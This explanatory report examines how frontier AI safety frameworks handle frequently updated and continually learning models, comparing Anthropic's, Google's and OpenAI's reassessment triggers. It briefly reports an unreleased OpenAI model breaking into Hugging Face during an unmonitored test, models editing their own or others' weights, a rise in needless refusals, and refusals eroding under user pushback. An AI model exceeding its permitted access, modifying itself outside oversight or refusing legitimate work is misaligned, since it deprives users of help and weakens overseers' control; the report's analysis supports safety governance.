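# Frontier safety frameworks and continuously updated AI models

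## Safety frameworks and the ways a deployed model changes

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what protections it will add if the tests find any. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a policy.

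Companies wrote most of these policies for models that stop learning before anyone outside the company uses them. The big deployed models now change every few weeks, and researchers are working on models that would keep learning from their users. How much a safety test from January still applies to the product in June depends on what changed in between.

### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. The most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In a biological threat model, for example, someone with a basic scientific education might try to make a known pathogen and get stuck where amateurs usually do. An AI model might then guide them through those steps.

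The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment and for a Critical model during development.

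Thresholds are written descriptions, so companies have to turn them into tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Seven of the twelve policies also commit the company to elicitation, a serious effort to get the model's best performance, because a carelessly prompted model looks safer than it is.

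The twelve policies describe two kinds of safeguards. Eleven policies include measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. All twelve include measures to limit what users can do with the model, through refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, or restricted access. Nine policies set conditions for holding back a release when the safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

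Finally, people in designated roles decide whether the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows all of this. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report on its testing. This one has chapters on threat modelling, separate evaluations for the High and Critical biological levels, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and the company's internal use of the model. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, quotes OpenAI as placing the variant of GPT-6.2 used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The variant also reached High for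 AI self-improvement. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, though this variant went first to paying subscribers, so the product's safety depends heavily on its safeguards.

Most of the thresholds concern a model's capabilities (what it is able to do) rather than its propensities (what it tends to do). Google DeepMind does have thresholds for misalignment, and the European Union's Code of Practice lets developers define risk levels partly by propensities, but frameworks mostly treat refusal training as a safeguard. A round of training that makes a model slightly less likely to refuse could therefore weaken the protection that the release decision relied on without changing any capability score.

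### Why a frozen model makes a test result transferable

Training changes a model's weights until the developer stops and saves a copy, called a snapshot. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, assess it and then release it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that safety testing depends on freezing the model far more than people notice. He describes a government institute that receives a model, runs a suite of tests on it and writes a report, after which the developer deploys the model. The report is useful because the deployed model is the same one the institute tested.

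*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (May 2026), puts this more exactly. A system's output to an input x comes from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, including its weights, stored memories and the earlier messages in the conversation. In a frozen system, z stays at its release value, z₀, however many conversations take place, so the distribution depends on x alone. Answers still vary because the model draws them at random, but the distribution for a given input is the same for a tester in January and a customer in June.

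Suppose testers send a dangerous request to the snapshot a thousand times and it complies four times. The best estimate of the compliance rate for a user who sends the same request under the same settings is also four in a thousand, and nobody has to test that user's copy.

Freezing a model does not guarantee that test results will hold in deployment. Users send requests that no tester thought of, and the testers may have worked with different tools or filters around the model. Evaluation of frozen models also has well-documented problems, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. Freezing does remove one source of error, the possibility that the model in use differs from the one tested.

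Developers also use the snapshot they assessed to calibrate the filters and monitors that run after release. One such monitor reads the model's written reasoning and flags suspicious patterns. If the model's way of reasoning later changes, the monitor may flag requests the model now handles well or miss a new kind of failure.

Frameworks do take some account of updates. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address when or how often evaluations must take place. A developer can treat a new version as a new model and test again. This works as long as versions arrive in distinct steps and somebody has time to assess each one.

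### What can change after release

Suppose a developer fully assesses a coding assistant, similar to the imaginary "CodeBot" in Barez's essay, in January. The assistant refuses to write malware, has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes reasonably secure code by default. The developer releases this version, which becomes the assessed baseline for comparing later versions as the product keeps changing.

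In March the developer puts the assistant through new post-training, the stage that follows initial training on huge amounts of text. Post-training shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. It changes the assistant's weights, and the developer knows exactly when they changed and has saved both versions.

From April the developer also trains on live user data. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to favour answers that score well. Here the score depends on whether programmers accept or reject a suggestion. The learning still happens offline. The developer gathers a batch of reactions, trains a copy of the model on them, checks the copy and then replaces the deployed model with it. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has run this loop at very short intervals. Developers also train general models on user data, and OpenAI's *Update to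 GPT-5 System Card* lists information that users provide among the training data for GPT-5.2.

In May the developer leaves the weights alone but changes the system around them. It rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and gives the assistant a tool for running commands on the user's machine. It also lets the model use more computing power to reason before answering, and loosens a filter that had annoyed customers. Any of these changes can matter as much as new weights. With the new tool, for example, an assistant that could only suggest an exploit in January can now run one.

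Much of how a deployed product behaves is determined outside the model's weights. When users send requests to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, cybersecurity requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Anthropic could change this routing without retraining anything, and users would then get a different model on the subjects that worry safety assessors. Such switching also complicates benchmarks. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine of Fable's tasks because a substitute model had taken them over, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

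The last kind of change, and the main reason the subject is considered difficult, is a model whose weights update during use. The coding assistant would adjust itself as programmers accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions, without being retrained in batches or replaced by a new version. Barez, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how refusals could weaken under such a system. Users push back when the assistant declines a request, and many of them are security professionals with a good reason or irritated developers. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it learns that pushback usually comes from someone legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it starts to comply sooner, even though nobody has attacked it. The same assistant might also learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate work. Lawfare makes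 the more general point that learning after release could add abilities a model never had, or bring back tendencies that the developer had trained out.

### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the learning is stored, which turns out to be a useful question for safety.

At CL0 the system is frozen and handles each query independently. At CL1, in-context learning, the system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. Any chatbot that remembers earlier messages in a conversation does this. At CL2 the system can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory feature and coding agents that keep notes in files are examples. At CL3 the system's parameters change persistently in response to experience. A system can combine these mechanisms, so one at CL3 will usually have a memory store as well.

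By this measure, few consumer products still use a plain frozen model. The coding assistant's weights stay fixed, but two users may get different answers to the same question because their histories differ.

The important gap is between CL2 and CL3. If a stored memory turns out to be harmful, someone can find the file and delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Barez compares the attempt to brain surgery. A developer with good records could go back to an earlier snapshot, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since. At both levels, a developer can let each user's copy learn separately or pool everyone's experience into a single model. Pooling leaves one changing model to test, while separate learning leaves one for each user, and a test of one copy then reveals rather little about the others.

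Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning by users, because neither involves a system adapting continuously and by itself. That boundary is sensible for a paper about learning systems but too narrow for a safety framework, since a new version is the most common way for users to end up with a model other than the one the assessors tested. For a framework, continuous updates include both new versions and fine-tuning by users.

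| Change to the coding assistant | Do the weights change? | What sets it off | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training | Yes, in distinct steps | Developer's decision | Outside the scale |
| Reinforcement learning on live user data | Yes, in batches | Developer's decision, on evidence from use | Outside the scale, though close to CL3 if fast and automatic |
| New system prompt, tool, filter or reasoning budget | No | Developer's decision | Outside the scale |
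| Earlier messages in a session | No | Use | CL1 |
| Stored memory or notes | No | Use | CL2 |
| Learning in the weights during use | Yes, with no natural stopping point | Use | CL3 |

The scheme is blurry in the second row. A developer who retrains on user reactions once a quarter is releasing versions. If the same developer automates the loop and runs it every hour, an outside observer would struggle to tell the result from CL3, even though every run leaves a snapshot behind. Each snapshot still gives an assessor a fixed model to test, but the hourly cycle leaves little time to test it before the next one arrives.

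### How often the big models change

OpenAI made seven releases or updates in under three months in autumn 2026, which gives a fair idea of the pace. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models for everyday work, followed on 22 September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week later. OpenAI published a safety document for an update to Sol and Luna on 7 October, and one for a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol came out on 17 November, and a chat variant of GPT-6.2 followed within a week.

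Other developers released models at a similar pace. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in late September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 by mid-November. In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public and Meta released its Muse Wonder models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. By late November, Google had added Gemini 4 Carbon and another model, Neon, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions among the month's releases.

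Counting launches overstates how often the model changes for any one user, because these models differ in price and purpose. Counting the changes a paying ChatGPT subscriber sees is a better measure. In October the ordinary chat moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Sol, while the models behind Work and Codex, ChatGPT's office and programming tools, stayed the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. The chat moved again, to GPT-6.2, about seven weeks later, in the last week of November. At that rate the coding assistant would go through six or seven new versions between its January assessment and the end of the year, plus any unannounced changes.

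A deployed model's behaviour can change noticeably in seven weeks. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 followed the safety rules for conversations with teenagers 91 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for GPT-6, and scored 24.3 percentage points higher on image recognition, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026). Geekweek also mentions a slight rise in needless refusals of legitimate requests, and a small decline relative to GPT-6 Sol in handling extremist material that combines text and images. Most of the changes made the model safer, but a test of GPT-6 from October would not have accurately described GPT-6.2 in several respects, some of them related to safety.

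### Names that stay put and names that move

To identify the model a test result describes, one needs a name that refers to a single snapshot, such as a dated label. "GPT-4-0613" referred only to the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023, and in its November 2026 statement on thresholds, OpenAI specified the 23 November version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT.

Other names are reassigned to newer models. Lebanon24's *تغيير كبير ينتظر مستخدمي ChatGPT.. ما الجديد؟* reports that the "Latest" entry in ChatGPT's menu switched to the new model in October, with GPT-5.6 Sol still available for comparison. Someone who had picked "Latest" in September and left the setting alone was using a different model in October. Interfaces for programmers often offer both fixed and reassignable names, and a company that builds on a reassignable name gets each new version without asking for it.

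Developers can also reuse a product name for a changed model, which is easier to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October safety document, covers an update to two models that had gone on sale under the same names barely two weeks earlier. In an older case, an October 2024 entry in METR's online list of evaluations reads "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original)". The word "original" distinguishes that model from a second, different one that Anthropic had just released under the same name.

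OpenAI did document the October changes. It gave the updated Sol and Luna their own document, with results on refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), hallucinations and deception. For GPT-6.1 Terra it published only an addendum to an existing model's card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.2 card from December 2025 also relied on earlier cards, describing the overall approach to safety as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Reusing earlier work is reasonable when little has changed, but a reader who wants to know what OpenAI tested on a given version may have to look through several earlier documents.

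If a deployed model learned by updating its weights, any rule for when to name a new version would be arbitrary. Barez asks, for example, whether the model would become a new version after a million conversations or after ten million.

### Whether any frontier developer has deployed learning in the weights

In January 2026, Barez thought that continual learning at scale was still "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models. That judgement is now eleven months old and needs checking because the field changes quickly.

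The assumption that a model's weights stay fixed after deployment has held up, at least publicly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in the spring, describes frontier models' weights as frozen once the developer deploys them. If a model updated itself on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Researchers call the second problem catastrophic forgetting. It is as much a safety problem as a technical one, because a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that takes the prospect of weight-based learning seriously, also acknowledged that no frontier model had it. The releases of the following autumn were all distinct versions, and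 as of late November 2026 there is no public sign of a frontier developer letting a deployed model's weights learn from its users. A company could be trying this internally, and outsiders could not easily tell.

Research has moved faster than deployment. On 2 November Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra could edit the weights of another model directly. By changing 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, Astra raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. The small model also had a known bug. Barez told the newspaper that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same.

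Two weeks later, a group at the University of Illinois and five other universities posted a preprint about a model that edited itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, a set of graded practice problems and a workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

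This result is striking if it replicates, but nobody has yet shown that it does. It also falls some way short of CL3, because every session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated, and the model worked on practice problems with no users involved. The researchers want a person to approve every model made by a model.

The closest thing to a commercial product comes from Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees that is not one of the frontier companies. It sells a platform that collects feedback from a client's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has raised $45 million and that its clients include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to train models on the finer points of contract analysis. The founders say that people keep control of the training. Clients want such a product because, without retraining,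 a coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library published in March, and it will repeat a mistake however often a programmer corrects it.

For now, the coding assistant that was assessed in January and gets new weights every few weeks fairly represents what frontier developers sell. Each version is still fixed, so someone could test it in full, but the frameworks determine whether anyone has to.

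## When the labs' frameworks require a new assessment

A framework can require a new assessment when the developer is about to release something, when a model has become more capable, when enough time has passed, or when a model is moving to a new stage of use, such as from a research cluster to the company's own staff. Most frameworks combine several of these triggers. They differ mainly in how much the duty to assess depends on the developer's judgment. Anyone can tell when an assessment is due under a six-month rule, but if the duty depends on whether a new version is "significantly more capable", the developer decides whether it has to do one.

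### The numerical rules of 2023 to 2025

The first frameworks set numerical thresholds for new assessments. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, committed the company to testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

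Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer triples its computing power and better methods triple what each unit achieves, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic's rule would have required a test when effective compute reached four times its starting level, and the next at sixteen times.

The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements that need little compute. For example, the coding assistant's new post-training in March might have barely changed the compute measure, but the rule would still have required a test by April.

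A model can cross a threshold between tests without anyone noticing. Anthropic tried to address this with a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model passes its test at effective compute C, so the next test is due at 4C. If the model would become dangerous at 3C, nobody would find out in time. The test at C therefore had to show that even a model at 6C would stay below the threshold. This left some room for error, because the next test was due at 4C.

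On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that the available techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The teams finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and used the extra days to improve their elicitation.

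In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule that set aside 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, because such specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

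### Why judgement replaced the numbers

OpenAI had a further reason to stop using training compute to decide when a new assessment is due. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it cites advances in reasoning "that can unlock new capabilities without as much training." A rule based on a multiple of training compute would miss a model that improves because it spends longer reasoning before it answers. The 2025 text contains no doubling rule, and OpenAI did not mention the removal in its list of twelve changes.

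Google has dropped both of its numbers too. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the buffer as "alert thresholds" set slightly below the dangerous level. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. But the right size for a buffer depends on the time between assessments, and Google no longer commits to an interval.

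These are good reasons for dropping the particular numbers, though without them outsiders can no longer catch a developer missing a deadline. Anthropic could report a three-day delay because anyone can count three months, but nobody could show that a company was three days late in noticing that a model had become significantly more capable.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy from scratch in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still sets a schedule, but it now calls for a single Risk Report covering all of the company's models. Anthropic promises to publish this report every three to six months. In it, the company presents its evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk.

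Each Risk Report describes the situation as of a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model that Anthropic had publicly deployed by that date, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model in an earlier report. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report does not accompany each new release.

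Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model sooner in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days.

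The 30 days run from the company's own determination, so the model may already have been at work inside Anthropic for some time.

An ordinary update that meets neither condition can go up to about seven months without being covered by a published Risk Report, because the policy allows 30 days between a report's coverage date and its publication, and six months between reports. Suppose a report covers versions up to 1 January and is published on 31 January. A version that goes on sale on 2 January would miss that report, and the next one might not be published until 31 July, 210 days after the version went on sale. If Anthropic published every three months and covered everything up to the day of publication, every version would be covered within three months.

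A short-lived version might never appear in a Risk Report, because the report only has to include models in public use on its coverage date. Two coverage dates can be almost seven months apart. At ordinary ChatGPT's pace of a new version every seven weeks, four successive versions could be released and replaced in that time. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic has kept at least some older models in service. For example, Opus 4.8 still handled cybersecurity requests after Opus 5.5 came out.

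System cards, which come out with new models, fill much of the gap. Anthropic allows the risk analysis of an individual model to be published in its system card. But it aims to hold Risk Reports to "a higher standard of thoroughness and coverage than our system cards", and its policy doesn't specify what a system card must contain or which updates need one. When a newly named Claude model is released, customers can expect test results that day and a fuller assessment of the risks some months later.

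A change that comes without a new model name, such as a looser filter, may not get either document right away. For such changes, Anthropic promises to keep its practices consistent with the safeguards described in its last Risk Report, or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report.

### Google's two-part test

Google requires a full assessment before a model's first release and then uses a procedure to decide whether later versions need another. It counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". If Google had made the coding assistant, it would count the January version and all the retrained versions after it as one model, however much their behaviour had changed.

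Google calls its full assessment a critical capability assessment. Testers run early warning evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities directly, and compare the results with Google's capability thresholds. The main thresholds are called "critical capability levels". In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for less severe but still significant harm. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk.

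A cheaper check follows when a post-training run finishes. In this "material capability change assessment", Google compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. It looks at scores on general benchmarks and at characteristics such as the model's size and the kinds of input it can handle. A new full assessment is due only if both of these conditions hold:

- The version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
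- Google believes that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

Suppose the assistant's March version solves far more programming tasks than the January one. That is a clear gain in capability, so whether Google needs a new full assessment depends on why it accepted the risk in January. If it argued that the assistant was far from able to carry out serious cyberattacks, better programming could well undermine that argument. Google might then run some automated early warning evaluations to check. If the results were still far below the threshold, the January argument would hold and Google would not need a new full assessment. If the March version had improved only at translating manuals into Portuguese, Google could have skipped the evaluations.

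Among the three largest developers, Google has the clearest procedure for updates, because a routine check comes before anyone has to decide whether to test in full. However, the check relies on general benchmarks, which can miss a narrow skill. For example, a model might learn to exploit one class of vulnerability without any visible change in its overall coding score. A new tool or a larger reasoning budget also does not trigger the check, since neither involves a post-training run. Google tries to account for such additions by giving the model suitable tools and extra computing power during its early warning evaluations, which works for the tools that testers foresee.

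Google also does not commit to publishing the result of the quick check. If Google releases a new version without a new full assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the version passed the quick check or nobody ran the check.

Some internal uses need approval as well. Once a model has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or misalignment, Google's governance body must accept the remaining risk before staff use the model for high-risk work, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

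### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI's central rule covers updates from the start. OpenAI applies its framework to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless a Safeguards Report already deals with the dangers at that level. A Safeguards Report sets out the protections against a particular danger and the evidence that they work, while a Capabilities Report records the test results. OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers:

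- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, including significant ones that only its own staff use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- any significant change in the conditions under which it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable";
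- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from the outputs of larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI may also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

The provision on deployment conditions covers more than Google's quick check because it includes changes outside the model's weights. Adding the tool that let the coding assistant run commands on a user's machine would probably count as such a change.

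OpenAI's provision on incremental updates is somewhat circular. The framework covers an ordinary update only if its capabilities jump unexpectedly, but OpenAI needs some sort of test to discover such a jump. The framework requires automated tests for every covered model, but it has no equivalent of Google's routine check for whether an update is covered. Developers presumably look at benchmark scores anyway, though the framework does not require them to.

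In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This exemption was broad in April 2025, when OpenAI did not think even its most advanced models could pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It has much less effect now. The ChatGPT variant of GPT-6.2 is at High or Critical in all three areas OpenAI tracks, so the exemption does not cover fine-tuned versions of it.

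Models this capable run into a different difficulty, because the central rule concerns thresholds that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The more thresholds a model has crossed, the fewer reasons the rule gives for treating an update to it as new. Once OpenAI has a report for High capability in biology, an update that stays at High crosses no new threshold. If OpenAI has reports for all the levels that GPT-6.2 has reached, the only thresholds left are Critical for biology and Critical for AI self-improvement. New frontier models are still covered, and OpenAI can decide that an old report no longer fits.

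In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argues that testing has to speed up because the company can now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It therefore runs a suite of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or a study in a biology laboratory.

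Dividing the work between automated tests and deep dives is sensible when a new version arrives every seven weeks. But the automated tests are only proxies, and OpenAI relies on the deep dives to confirm that those tests measure the right things. It describes the deep dives as periodic and sets no minimum frequency. It also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

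The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure "more sensible" than the old one but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance that OpenAI has to reach.

### An update that only weakens refusals

Suppose April's training on user reactions makes the coding assistant refuse to write malware half as often, without making it more capable. Someone who could not get help writing malware in March can now get it.

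Under Google's two-part test, this update would not lead to a new full assessment, since both conditions require a gain in capability. Google's rules on deployment mitigations partly cover this case. Google lists safety post-training among its safeguards and refusal rates among the evidence that safeguards work. A model that has reached a misuse threshold may go to outside users only after the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google notes that "model" can mean a single version, so one could read these rules as requiring Google to review the safeguards of each new version.

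A narrower reading is also possible, in which only one review is required, before the first release. Google says only that its risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated" after deployment in response to monitoring and incidents. On that reading, the weaker refusals would be discovered after people had already started using the model.

If the assistant is below all of Google's thresholds, the framework treats its risk as acceptable regardless of how often it refuses requests. The reasoning is that a model without dangerous capabilities cannot contribute much to severe harm even if it answers everything. This is reasonable for severe harms, but it makes the framework depend on measuring capabilities accurately.

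Google has a slightly different rule for misalignment. Once a model's situational awareness and capacity for stealth reach a certain level, Google carries out "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk, though it does not specify how often. These assessments may take the model's propensities into account, so a change in behaviour could be considered at the next one even without any gain in capability.

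OpenAI's capability tests would give the April version of the assistant the same scores as the March one, because OpenAI runs them on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI could decide that its old Safeguards Report no longer applied, although its examples of when a report stops applying concern access and features. It also promises to review its safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they "are not working as expected", but someone would have to find that evidence first.

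Whether Anthropic requires an early analysis of a public model depends on capability, so the update would not qualify. Its rule for internal models refers to risk, so worse behaviour might count under that rule. Anthropic also plans to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as robust over time, and it says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

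This treatment of refusals is defensible. New biology or cyber tests would not measure them, and filters and monitoring may stop a request that the model itself no longer refuses, so a review of the safeguards is the right response. But while Google commits to a quick capability test after every update, none of the three developers commits to a quick refusal test. OpenAI does run such tests, since it published refusal results for GPT-6.2 and for the October update to Sol and Luna, though its framework would allow it to release an update without them.

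### Whether OpenAI's rewritten framework has appeared

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

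This is a problem for any trigger based on the developer's own estimate of capability, because if the estimate is too low, the precautions that depend on it never begin. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which requires roughly 20 per cent extra computing power. That rule still refers to capability, but it applies to a whole class of models and does not require anyone to guess what a particular model might attempt.

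As of late November 2026, there is no public sign of the new framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The company's news page, *Safety*, lists posts from 7 October to 9 November on subjects such as teenage users and the detection of misalignment, but none on a new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. This gives OpenAI a clear trigger based on stage of use, but the April 2025 text remains the latest published version of the framework.

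In that text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before the update.

### The other developers

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 with shorter rules on timing. Amazon, whose approach was closest to Google's, promised to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could make them meaningfully more capable. xAI, unusually, set a numerical limit on behaviour. Its models were to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted queries in its tests. An update that only weakened refusals could therefore breach the limit, but the breach would be detected only if someone ran the tests again.

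| Framework | When an assessment is due | What happens with later updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, for all covered models together | Earlier analysis of a "significantly more capable" public model or a significantly riskier internal one |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model | Quick check after post-training; full assessment if a capability gain could undermine the safety justification |
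| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Before external deployment of every frontier model | Covered if capabilities jump unexpectedly or changed conditions make the old reports inapplicable |
| Amazon (2025) | During training and before deployment of a new frontier model | New evaluation before major updates that could meaningfully raise capabilities |
| Microsoft (2025) | Screening during pre-training, after it and before deployment | Deeper assessment if the screening finds signs of high-risk capabilities |
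| Meta (2025) | During development of its most advanced models | Further evaluation when indicators of capability call for it |
| xAI (2025) | At deployment, against numerical limits on test results | An update could breach a limit through behaviour alone |

### Releases that tested the wording

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for programmers, without a system card. Critics objected that the company had published one for earlier models of similar importance. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get its own card. In May Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, a reasoning model for which OpenAI had published a system card.

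The second version of the Preparedness Framework came out the day after GPT-4.1. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and named six earlier releases as examples, which did not include GPT-4.1. In the framework, OpenAI promises public results for "major deployments". It defines neither "frontier model" nor "major deployment", so the text is consistent with its reply about GPT-4.1 but would also have been consistent with a different reply.

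Heidecke's argument is partly persuasive. If OpenAI had already tested a more capable model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker model was unlikely to cross a new capability threshold. But the comparison gives no information about refusals, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI's ranking of its own models.

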